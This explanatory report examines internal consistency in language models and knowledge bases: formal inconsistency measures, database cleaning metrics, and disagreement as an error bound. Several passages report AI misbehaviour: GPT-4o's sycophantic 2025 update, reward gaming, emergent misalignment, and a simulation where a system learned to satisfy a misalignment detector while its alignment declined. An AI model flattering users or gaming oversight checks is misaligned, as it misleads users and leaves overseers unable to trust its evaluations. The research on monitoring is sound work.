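# Measuring internal consistency in language models and knowledge bases, and whether inconsistency warns of drift

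## What internal consistency is and how it could warn of drift

Internal consistency is agreement among the statements or answers of a single version of a system. A system is internally consistent when everything it asserts could be true at once, its estimates fit a single set of odds, and its preferences fit a single ranking. Checking this doesn't require knowing which statements are true. For example, if an archive gives two opening dates for the same bridge, a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing when the bridge opened.

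The property applies to both knowledge bases and language models. A knowledge base is a stored collection of statements that a computer can query and reason over, such as the list of drugs and their interactions behind a hospital's prescribing system. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, on which its behavior depends. Engineers keep changing both kinds of system after release, and a change can disrupt things it wasn't meant to affect. A rise in inconsistency might be an easily measured sign of such disruption.

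### How people update knowledge bases and language models

Any change to a system's contents or weights after its makers first build it counts here as an update. For a knowledge base, the basic updates are adding a statement and deleting one. Logicians have studied these operations since the 1980s, mostly through the AGM model, which takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations. Expansion adds a statement and removes nothing. Contraction removes a statement, together with enough others that the remainder no longer implies it. Revision adds a statement and removes whatever would contradict it. If K is the collection before the change, revising it by a statement p amounts to removing "not p" and then adding p:

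K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The formula leaves a choice open, because several different deletions may each restore consistency, and logic alone does not settle which to prefer.

AGM also assumes that K contains every logical consequence of its members. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so under this assumption all inconsistent collections are the same collection. A knowledge base that lists its statements without their consequences avoids this problem, so one such base can be more inconsistent than another. Formal inconsistency measures quantify that difference.

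Developers update a language model by changing its weights, which all of its answers depend on, rather than by editing a list of statements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, OpenAI scores the responses with a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This is called preference training when the ratings reflect what people prefer. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model this way in about a year.

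Model editing is narrower. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which an editor picks a fact with a subject, a relation and an object (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*) and changes the weights until the relevant prompt produces the new object. Ideally, answers that depend on the fact also change and unrelated answers stay the same. Hase and colleagues saw no obvious reason why a little extra training on one input and output should lead to anything like a reasoned revision of everything connected with it. An update that changes only some of the connected answers will leave contradictions behind.

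### What "belief" and "value" mean here

Here, a belief is a stable pattern in what a system asserts, and a value is a stable pattern in what it chooses or recommends. Neither word implies that the system has an inner life. A knowledge base's beliefs are its stored statements and whatever follows from them. It can also hold values, since logicians have extended the AGM model of belief revision, with some modification, to norms and to sentences of the form "p is at least as good as q".

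*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a behavioral definition of belief from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when asked directly. Whether models' answers are stable enough to count as beliefs is an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then summarized a model's view of each case as a single number between 0 and 1 and tried to predict its remaining answers from that number. The predictions put outcomes in the right order 80% to 95% of the time for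 the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. "Value" has a similar meaning in this report.

If, as in these definitions, consistency is part of what it means for a model to have a belief, then a model that answers inconsistently on a topic has no settled belief about it. A rise in inconsistency could therefore mean that the model has lost a belief without forming a new one.

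### Four properties that share a name

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that researchers had no agreed definition of "consistency" and that some definitions contradicted each other. Four properties grouped under the term need separate names.

| Property | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Ask the same question again | The model gives a treaty's date as 1648, then as 1658 |
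| Paraphrase consistency | Reword the question | "Is this mushroom edible?" gets a yes, and "Can people safely eat this mushroom?" gets a no |
| Logical consistency | Ask different questions with a logical link | The model affirms that all birds have lungs and that penguins are birds, but denies that penguins have lungs |
| Coherence of probabilities and preferences | Collect estimates or choices and look for one probability distribution or ranking that fits them all | The model ranks tea above coffee, coffee above water, and water above tea |

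Most models choose each word with some randomness, which operators can adjust, and repeat consistency depends partly on this setting. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling with a lot of randomness can make a model look less consistent than it is in ordinary use. Testing paraphrase consistency requires the tester to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. Tests of logical consistency use rules such as negation (a statement and its opposite cannot both be true) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). Researchers can apply any of these tests to moral questions as well as factual ones.

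Coherence concerns whether a model's numbers and choices fit together. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. The refusal contradicts the estimate, because a bettor who risks one dollar to win two comes out ahead on average whenever the event's probability is above one third. But they also found that in weaker models, contradictory replies can sometimes reflect a single underlying estimate that the model translates badly into different formats, so a contradiction does not always mean that the underlying belief is unstable.

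Internal consistency is different from text coherence, which means that a single reply is readable and stays on topic. A model can write two coherent essays that contradict each other on every point.

### Inconsistency, difference and drift

All four properties describe a single version of a system. The difference between two versions is a separate quantity, and inconsistency can occur without it, or it without inconsistency. Suppose version 1 of a model recommends a certain medicine under every wording of the question, and version 2 advises against it under every wording. The versions then differ as much as possible, but neither is inconsistent. If instead both versions contradict themselves on the same 5% of questions, there is inconsistency but no sign of change. Only a rise in inconsistency after an update could count as evidence that the update disturbed something.

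Comparing versions of a model also requires measuring how much the answers vary within one version. Kaplan cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When researchers repeated the questions to a single version, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A gap of a few percentage points between releases may therefore be only noise.

Not every real change is a fault, since people also update systems to reflect new facts and correct errors. Here, drift means a change in beliefs or values between versions that the update was not meant to cause. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clear case. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, with replies that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had meant the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Its early assessment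 was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Other cases are harder to classify, because the same new sentence can justify different changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If a friend says the object is a book, the person can conclude that there is no magazine on the table. If the friend says somebody has since put a book on the table, the person can't conclude anything about the magazine. Anyone judging whether a system's answers changed for good reason therefore has to know whether the update added information about an unchanged world or reported a change in the world.

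Sometimes even that is not enough. Hase and colleagues consider an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both could now be American, both Canadian, or both something else. There is no accepted theory for deciding what else should change, so in such cases the line between a justified revision and an unwanted side effect is blurred.

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) make a similar distinction in *BeliefShift* for the opinions of people who talk with language models over many sessions. They count a change as revision when new evidence causes it and as drift when the model's nudging does. They study users' beliefs rather than successive versions of a model, but in both cases the cause of a change matters as much as its size.

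### The hypothesis

The hypothesis under test is that an update that disturbs a system's beliefs or values leaves contradictions, which tests can find before the harm shows in other ways. The reasoning is that training seldom changes all related answers equally. After such an update, some answers would fit the new pattern and others the old one, so tests would detect inconsistency while most individual replies still looked normal.

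Sycophancy is plausibly a form of drift that inconsistency could reveal, since a model that endorses whatever view the user holds will endorse opposite views for different users. OpenAI reports no consistency measurements from the April 2025 sycophancy episode, so it is unknown whether contradictions had increased before the launch.

Consistency checks need no answer key, which is much of their appeal. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed them for systems whose answers people cannot grade. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. In general, a tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then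 checks whether the model's answers are related in that way.

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. They took 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect who is winning. The engine rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The check exposed errors even though no human could have graded the individual ratings.

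The check did not reveal which of the two ratings was wrong. Passing such a check also proves little, because a model can be consistent and still be mistaken or harmful. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be consistent with themselves suppressed reward gaming but amplified sycophancy.

Advocates of the hypothesis present it as a conjecture that still needs testing. In *Forensic Early-Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Models*, posted on a European Commission discussion platform, Ruiz proposes watching for contradictions between a model's text, code and reasoning, and for changes in how it interprets identical prompts, but provides no data. In a later reply on the same page, Ruiz concedes that a system can change its way of reasoning "while remaining formally coherent", which a consistency check would miss.

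There is some evidence for a related claim, that instability in a conversation precedes failures later in it. In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*, Pendyala scored 1,994 turns from 237 conversations on five pass-or-fail criteria, such as factual grounding and readiness to revise. With the most favorable settings, a failure within the next five turns was 58% more likely after highly unstable stretches than after stable ones. Instability did not predict hallucinations (invented facts). The 58% figure comes from only 22 conversations, and because the instability score counts recent failures, the result may mostly show that failures cluster. The study also covers failures within a conversation, not failures after an update.

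*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples produces broadly harmful behavior. It reports that after such fine-tuning, models answering questionnaires in character gave more varied answers when the same question was repeated. This fits the hypothesis that inconsistency warns of drift, but it does not establish that the variation came before the harmful behavior.

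In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask whether a well-behaved system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behavior with fixed, imperfect tests. They think this is probably false of current AI agents, and note that the central assumptions are untested. But when they trained a system against a fixed misalignment detector in a simple simulation, it gradually learned to satisfy the detector while its alignment declined. Consistency checks, like any warning sign, might lose their value in the same way if developers trained models to pass them.

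### What a warning sign needs

A useful warning sign flags most harmful updates (a high hit rate) and few harmless ones (a low false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rate matters more than it may seem, because most updates are presumably harmless.

Take an invented example with 100 updates, of which 5 are harmful. The sign catches 4 of the 5, a hit rate of 80%. It also flags 30% of the 95 harmless updates, which comes to 28.5 on average. That makes 32.5 alarms in all, and only 4 of them are real, or about one in eight. In symbols, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of updates that are harmful, then

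share of alarms that are real = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.285) ≈ 0.12

If the hit rate stayed the same, the sign could flag only about 4 of the 95 harmless updates for half of its alarms to be real. In the original example, the absence of an alarm still lowers the risk that an update is harmful from 5% to about 1.5%, because one of the 67.5 unflagged updates is harmful.

False alarms are a realistic worry because a justified revision that reaches only some of the connected answers will raise inconsistency without harming the system's values. Measurements inside a model can have a related problem. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' internal activity along seven directions associated with alignment and found that harmless fine-tuning could also shift it substantially. The pattern across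 all seven directions still separated dangerous training from harmless training, but the amount of movement alone would have been misleading. Inconsistency is also measured as an amount, so someone has to decide how large a rise should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful updates but also flags more harmless ones.

The last requirement is lead time, which is how long before the harm becomes visible by other means the sign appears. OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic update on a Friday, and by Sunday early use had made it clear that something was wrong. A sign on Saturday would have gained a day, while one during testing could have stopped the launch if the company had acted on it. Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal tests and user trials looked good.

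Access to a model's internals does not guarantee early warning either. According to Kaplan, the internal measure that Nghiem and colleagues built detects a significant shift only at about the stage of training when tests of the model's answers also begin to show misalignment. The measure can still spare developers repeated behavioral tests, which is partly why it was built, but it gives them little time to act before the behavior changes.

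## Formal measures of inconsistency in knowledge bases

Detecting a rise in inconsistency requires a way to measure it, and logicians have proposed many measures for knowledge bases. An inconsistency measure is a function that assigns each knowledge base a number, which is zero when the base is consistent and larger when it is more inconsistent. Parisi and Grant (2019), in *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases*, date the idea back more than 40 years, though systematic work began only in the early 2000s.

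### Why "consistent or not" is too coarse

In classical logic, a knowledge base is either consistent or inconsistent, with no degrees in between, because a single contradiction implies every sentence. Suppose a knowledge base contains both p and "not p", and let q be any statement, such as "whales are fish". Because p is in the base, "p or q" follows. Because "not p" is also in the base, p can't be what makes "p or q" true, so q follows. The same steps prove "not q".

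A yes-or-no consistency check is nearly useless for tracking inconsistency, because once a knowledge base contains one contradiction, the result stays the same however many more an update adds. It is also little help to people making repairs, who need to know which problems are worst. Corea, Grant and Thimm (2022), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications*, point out that existing tools for business-process rules could find contradictory sets of rules but couldn't compare their severity.

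### Six measures on one example

Most measures start from minimal inconsistent subsets. A minimal inconsistent subset is a set of statements that contradict one another but stop doing so if any one of them goes. Each such set is one self-contained conflict. Consider

K = {p, not p, q, p implies not q, r}

K has two conflicts, {p, not p} and {p, q, p implies not q}. The second is a conflict because p and the implication together yield "not q", which contradicts q. The set {p, not p, q} is also inconsistent, but it isn't minimal, because a contradiction remains without q. The statement r is in neither conflict, so logicians call it a free formula.

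| Measure | Definition | Value for K |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 1 if the base is inconsistent, 0 if not | 1 |
| Conflict count | Number of minimal inconsistent subsets | 2 |
| Size-weighted count | Sum of 1/size over the minimal inconsistent subsets | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 |
| Statements involved | Number of statements that belong to at least one conflict | 4 |
| Fewest removals | Smallest number of deletions that restores consistency | 1 |
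| Contension | Smallest number of basic propositions that must count as both true and false | 1 |

The size-weighted count gives less weight to conflicts that need many statements because they are considered less blatant. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, for example, the statements "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on up to ticket 1,000 together contradict "some ticket will win". Each statement is reasonable alone, and the conflict needs all 1,001 of them. It adds 1/1,001 to the score, while a flat contradiction between two statements adds 1/2. *Comparison of SAT-based and ASP-based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement* (2023) gives a reason to weigh such cases differently: when a conflict involves every statement in a base, no statement is safe to rely on.

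The fewest-removals measure is 1 for K because deleting p ends both conflicts.

Contension uses a logic with three truth values: true, false and "both". "Both" ranks between false and true. "And" takes the lower value of its parts, "or" takes the higher, and the negation of "both" is "both". A statement is acceptable if its value is true or "both". In K, let p be "both", and let q and r be true. Then p and "not p" each have the value "both". "p implies not q" means "not p or not q", so it takes the higher of "both" and "false", which is "both". Every statement in K is then acceptable, and only p needed the value "both".

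*(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) divides measures into those based on whole statements and those based on the propositions inside them. Of the six measures, only contension is in the second group. The distinction matters for long statements, because a single conflict between two of them may involve one proposition or twenty.

The measures can disagree about which of two bases is worse. Compare

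A = {p1, not p1, p2, not p2}

B = {p, not p, not p and q, not p and r}

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict count | 2 | 3 |
| Size-weighted count | 1 | 3/2 |
| Statements involved | 4 | 4 |
| Fewest removals | 2 | 1 |
| Contension | 2 | 1 |

All three conflicts in B involve p, so deleting p resolves them all. The two conflicts in A share nothing, so each needs its own deletion. If an update turned A into B, the number of conflicts would rise from two to three, while the minimum number of deletions needed would fall from two to one. Anyone who uses inconsistency as a warning sign therefore has to choose the measure before looking at the results, because otherwise they could probably find one that supports whatever conclusion they prefer.

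None of the six measures depends on what a contradiction is about. In *Revisiting Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, Besnard (2014) accepts this as a limit of the whole approach, arguing that one contradiction may be more worrying than another but that this has nothing to do with the amount of inconsistency. The measures can also fail to reflect differences in scope. Corea and colleagues compare two process rules that contradict each other about the next step with two that contradict each other about every later step. Five of the measures above give both pairs the same score, so they designed new measures that reflect how long a contradiction lasts.

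### What a measure should satisfy

To narrow the choice, logicians propose postulates, which are properties that a reasonable measure should have. Besnard examines four that Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny introduced. Writing I(K) for the score of K, they are:

- Consistency: I(K) = 0 exactly when K is consistent.
- Monotony: adding statements to K never lowers I(K).
- Free-formula independence: adding a statement that belongs to no conflict leaves I(K) unchanged.
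- Dominance: if a statement α does not contradict itself and implies β, then adding α to K gives at least as high a score as adding β.

| Measure | Consistency | Monotony | Free-formula independence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size-weighted count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statements involved | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
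| Fewest removals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contension | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Four of the measures fail dominance, as a small example shows. Suppose a base contains three statements about a bridge: it is open and has two lanes; it is not open; it is not open and needs repair. Adding "the bridge is open" should not raise the score under dominance, because the first statement already implies it. But the conflict count rises from 2 to 4, the size-weighted count from 1 to 2, the number of statements involved from 3 to 4, and the fewest removals from 1 to 2. In a base that stores the same claim in several forms, repetition alone can raise these scores.

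Contension stays at 1 in the bridge example but fails dominance in more unusual cases. The set {a, not a, not b} scores 1. Adding "a, and either not a or b" leaves the score at 1, because a already counts as both true and false. Adding b instead raises the score to 2, even though the first statement implies b in classical logic.

Besnard doubts that dominance is right. Suppose a hotel's records state that all 26 rooms are occupied. "Room 1 is empty" implies the weaker statement "either room 1 is empty or the other 25 all are", so under dominance, adding the weaker statement to the records can't give a higher inconsistency score than adding the stronger one. By Besnard's reasoning it reasonably could, since the weaker statement could conflict with the records about 25 rooms and the stronger one conflicts about only one.

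Besnard also objects to free-formula independence. Suppose a set of minutes contains the statements "Ana came and the motion passed" and "Ben came and the motion did not pass", and someone adds "Ana and Ben did not both come". The new statement is compatible with either of the others alone, so it belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset, and the postulate requires the score to stay the same. Yet the first two statements together imply that both people came, which the new statement denies. Contension rises from 1 to 2, because either Ana's or Ben's attendance must now count as both true and false. Contension therefore fails the postulate, although *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (Thimm, 2014) lists it among the measures that pass.

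Some postulates contradict each other, so no measure can satisfy them all. For example, Parisi and Grant discuss one that requires every minimal inconsistent subset, measured on its own, to score exactly 1, and another that requires larger subsets of this kind to score less than smaller ones. The conflict count satisfies the first, and the size-weighted count satisfies the second.

Even the consistency postulate has exceptions. Corea and Thimm (2019), in *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases*, cite a case study in which 27% of the business rules analyzed at a large insurance company contained modeling errors. To find such errors, they want to measure only conflicts that involve at least one rule, because the facts about a customer are given and nobody may change them to fit the rules. A base whose only contradiction lies between two facts should therefore score zero, which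 violates the consistency postulate. Corea and Thimm set requirements for this use and show that the standard measures don't meet them.

The drastic measure is the only one of the six that satisfies all four postulates, but it is the least useful for tracking because it has only two values. Thimm (2017), in *On the Expressivity of Inconsistency Measures (Extended Abstract)*, proposes judging measures partly by how many knowledge bases they can tell apart.

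### How growth can look like decay

Monotony creates a problem when comparing versions of a knowledge base over time. A measure of the total amount of inconsistency, known as an absolute measure, can't fall when people only add statements. Suppose a base has 10,000 statements, 100 of them involved in conflicts. A year later its editors have added 10,000 more, of which only 50 are involved in conflicts, all with one another. Judged only by the number of statements involved, which has risen from 100 to 150, the base would seem to be getting worse, even though the new statements are half as likely to be involved in conflicts as the old ones.

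Removing statements from a knowledge base never raises an absolute measure of inconsistency, so a base can appear to improve while its editors delete good information. An empty base has the best possible score, zero. An update that removes some statements and adds others can raise or lower the score.

Monotony also fails under some common database rules. If an order refers to a customer who is missing from the records, adding the customer removes the inconsistency. For this reason, *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) does not require monotony over the data.

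The growth problem is usually addressed with a relative measure, which divides the amount of inconsistency by some measure of size. Parisi and Grant, in *Relative Inconsistency Measures for Indefinite Databases with Denial Constraints*, compare a large database with a much smaller one that has almost as many inconsistencies. The large one has the higher absolute score, but most people would call the small one more inconsistent, and they would expect inconsistency to be given as a percentage. In the growth example above, the share of statements involved in conflicts falls from 1% to 0.75%, which matches the improvement in quality.

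A relative measure has to violate monotony, and it usually violates free-formula independence too. In K, four of the five statements (80%) belong to a conflict, and removing one (20%) is enough to restore consistency. Adding five harmless statements lowers these figures to 40% and 10%, although every contradiction remains. Parisi and Grant consider this drop desirable in a relative measure, but it is a weakness in a warning sign, because a bulk import of harmless statements could hide new contradictions. Reporting the absolute and relative figures together would help, as would scoring the same statements in every version.

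The choice of divisor also matters. To scale the conflict count, Parisi and Grant divide it by the largest number of minimal inconsistent subsets that a base of that size could have. For n statements this is the number of ways to choose half of them (rounding down if n is odd):

largest possible number of conflicts = C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)

The formula gives 10 for five statements, 252 for ten and about 10²⁹ for a hundred. The relative conflict count of K is therefore 2/10, or 0.2, but it falls to 2/252, or about 0.008, after the five harmless additions. In a large base, this ratio would be too close to zero to be very useful.

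An inconsistency score divided by the number of statements can still grow with the size of the knowledge base. If every pair of statements has the same small chance of conflicting, doubling the base roughly quadruples the number of pairs and so the number of conflicts. Conflicts per statement then roughly double, even though the quality of the statements hasn't changed. Dividing by the number of pairs removes this effect. Livshits and colleagues do this in their experiments, where they report the percentage of all record pairs that break a rule.

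Other measures use the strength of belief in each statement. *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) uses statements with probabilities and treats the probability that the whole base is inconsistent as something between an absolute and a relative measure. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measures inconsistency by the distance to the nearest consistent base.

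An engineer could also pool the statements of two successive versions and measure the inconsistency of the result. Corea, Kampik and Potyka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement*, do something similar for two parties who want to know how far their knowledge bases disagree without revealing the contents. They assume that each base is consistent on its own, so any conflict in the pool must be between the two. Applied to successive versions, the method would detect a complete reversal even if both versions were internally consistent, but it would also flag every justified correction.

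### The cost of computing a score

All of these measures can be slow to compute. Even checking whether the score is zero requires deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the propositions makes every statement true. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. With 30 propositions, there are more than a billion possible assignments. Thimm notes that computing any of the measures in his study is at least this hard, because each computation contains a satisfiability problem.

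In practice, programs called SAT solvers handle many large cases well. *Comparison of SAT-based and ASP-based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement* describes how to use them to find an exact score. The method uses a solver to test whether the score is at most some number, then halves the remaining range according to the result. If the score is a whole number between 0 and 1,000, this takes about ten tests. For the measures the paper studies, each test is still an NP-complete problem, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

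Counting conflicts can be worse, since a base of 20 statements could in principle have 184,756 minimal inconsistent subsets.

For very large bases, Thimm reads statements one at a time as a stream and updates an estimate of inconsistency. This worked well for two measures, contension and a new one based on the smallest collection of true-false assignments that makes every statement true in at least one of them. The new measure's score is the size of that collection minus one, so a consistent base, which needs only one assignment, scores zero. Thimm concludes that these estimates make large-scale measurement feasible. But estimation adds error, so a small rise in the score between two versions of a base might come from the method.

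### Measures for databases

A database separates its records from its integrity constraints, which are rules the records must obey, such as a rule that airports in the same country must be on the same continent. When records and rules conflict, either could be at fault. If rules count as ordinary statements, deleting one rule can "repair" thousands of conflicts at once. Parisi and Grant therefore define versions of the standard measures that assume the rules are correct and count only records. Corea and Thimm do the reverse for business rules, treating the facts as fixed and the rules as suspect.

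Some measures are much faster to compute when the rules are fixed. If every rule compares two records, every conflict contains at most two records, and a program can find them all by checking pairs. The minimum number of records to remove can still be hard to compute, because the program must find the smallest set that includes at least one record from every conflict. *Repair-Based Degrees of Database Inconsistency* (2018) shows that computing a measure based on such minimal repairs is NP-complete for several kinds of rule, but that fast approximations exist and small updates change the score only within narrow limits. The measure runs from 0 to 1, with 0 for a consistent database, according to *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023).

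Livshits and colleagues ask which measure would make a good progress bar for someone cleaning a database. They want four properties:

- Positivity: every inconsistent database has a score above zero.
- Monotonicity: making the rules stricter never lowers the score. This concerns the rules, unlike monotony, which concerns added statements.
- Bounded continuity: no single repair has an outsized effect compared with the repairs available in other states of the database.
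- Progression: as long as the database is inconsistent, some single repair lowers the score.

The drastic measure fails progression, since it usually stays at 1 until the last error is gone. The conflict count can fail monotonicity. If a table holds ten records and a rule allows at most four, any five records form a conflict, which makes 252 conflicts. A stricter rule that allows only one record makes any two records a conflict, which lowers the count to 45.

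The conflict count and the number of records involved both fail bounded continuity, and Livshits and colleagues' airport data shows how much they can jump after one error. All the airports in the data start with the same country and continent, so changing one airport's continent puts it in conflict with every other airport. In a sample of 10,000 records, this raises the number of records involved from 0 to 10,000, but raises the minimum number of removals needed to restore consistency only from 0 to 1. An alarm based on records involved would therefore react as strongly to a single typo as to errors throughout the data.

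The fewest removals satisfy all four properties but can be hard to compute, so Livshits and colleagues propose an easier substitute that allows fractional deletions. Give each record i a number xᵢ between 0 (keep) and 1 (delete), and then

minimize x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, with the x's in every conflict adding up to at least 1

If three records all conflict with one another, a real repair must delete two of them. The substitute can assign 1/2 to each, for a score of 1.5. For rules that compare pairs of records, the substitute's score is at least half the number of deletions a real repair needs. The substitute has all four properties when repairs consist of deletions, and it can be computed in a reasonable time.

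To test the measures, the researchers took seven real datasets and one synthetic one, all initially free of rule violations, and gradually corrupted samples of 10,000 records. They either forced violations of the rules or altered 1% of the values at random. The minimum number of removals and the fractional substitute rose almost in a straight line as errors accumulated. The conflict count mostly did too, but less steadily. The same measures fell almost steadily when HoloClean, an automatic cleaning system, repaired a hospital dataset.

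This is good evidence that a well-chosen measure can track accumulating errors, at least when the errors are scattered and the rules cover them. An error that breaks no rule leaves the score unchanged. If a faulty import moved every airport in the sample to the same wrong continent, the records would still agree with one another.

Running times depended mostly on how long it took to find the conflicts. For about 55,000 airport records, counting conflicts took 62 seconds and computing the fewest removals took 79. For a million tax records, the times were about 2.2 and 2.8 hours. On a dataset of 950,000 voters, the program reached the 24-hour limit before it had found all the conflicts.

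The guarantees for the fractional substitute cover deletions, but people usually fix a database by correcting values. Livshits and colleagues know of no measure for corrections that is as good and as quick to compute, and they construct a case in which any single correction that might help increases the number of rule violations. In everyday terms, suppose a phone number determines a postcode, a postcode determines a city, and a city determines a region. Four records share one phone number and postcode, but two list Northport in the north and two list Southport in the south. Each Northport record conflicts with each Southport record, which makes four violations. An editor who knows that Southport is right starts by correcting the city in one Northport record. That removes two violations but creates three, because the record now disagrees with the other Northport record about the city and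 with both Southport records about the region. The total rises to five and reaches zero only after the editor has corrected the city and region in both records.

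## What theory says consistency can reveal

An inconsistency score counts conflicts between answers, but a tester can also use it to work out a minimum error rate without an answer key. If a question has only one right answer, at least one of any two different answers to it must be wrong.

### What disagreement proves about error

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 factual questions, each in two wordings, and the two answers differ for 20 of them. Each of those 20 pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of 10%. In general,

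average error ≥ disagreement rate / 2

The true error rate can be much higher than the minimum implied by inconsistent answers, because both answers in a differing pair may be wrong and matching answers may share a mistake. Repeating a question more times can raise that minimum. If a model answers one question ten times and its most common answer appears six times, at least four answers are wrong, since only one of the different answers can be right.

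A model that never disagrees with itself can have any error rate from 0% to 100%, so measuring disagreement cannot set an upper limit on error. For example, a model that always dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067 instead of 1066 is perfectly consistent and always wrong.

A rise in disagreement doesn't prove a rise in error either. Suppose a model gets 30 of the 100 questions wrong in both wordings and another 20 wrong in one wording only. Its average error is 40% and its disagreement rate is 20%. An update then corrects the 20 completely and the 30 in only one wording. Average error falls to 15%, while disagreement rises to 30%. A tester without an answer key would see only the rise in disagreement and might conclude that the update had made the model worse.

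### When disagreement equals error

If two models have the same error rate, their disagreement rate can be anything from zero to twice that rate. For image classifiers, it is often close to the error rate. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal noticed this pattern in 2020 for pairs of neural networks trained on separate data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that the pattern also holds approximately when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples.

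In one experiment, networks were trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Networks with different starting weights misclassified 33.7% of the test pictures and disagreed with each other on 30.7%. When only the order of the training examples differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. The disagreement rate alone, which can be measured without labels, would have given the error rate to within about three percentage points.

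Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to calibration. A group of networks is calibrated if the share of networks that choose a category matches how often that category is right. For example, among pictures that 80% of the networks classify as cats, 80% should be cats.

Suppose that for each of 100 pictures, 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree about a picture with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the group is calibrated, 80 of the pictures show cats and 20 show dogs. A random network then gets, on average, 20% of the cats wrong (16 pictures) and 80% of the dogs wrong (another 16), so its error rate is also 32%. With any other share q in place of 80%, disagreement and error both equal 2q(1 − q), so they match across the whole collection.

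If calibration fails, the match fails too. Disagreement depends only on how the networks vote, while error also depends on what the pictures show.

| Cats among the 100 pictures | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 20% |
| 80 (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 50 | 32% | 50% |
| 0 | 32% | 80% |

Jiang and colleagues proved that the average gap between disagreement and error is never larger than a certain measure of calibration error. But measuring calibration requires labels, as they acknowledge, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. They also tested whether calibration can be assumed, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on a second dataset that included images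 from another source. The guarantee is weakest when disagreement is high or the data is unfamiliar, which is when a warning would be most useful.

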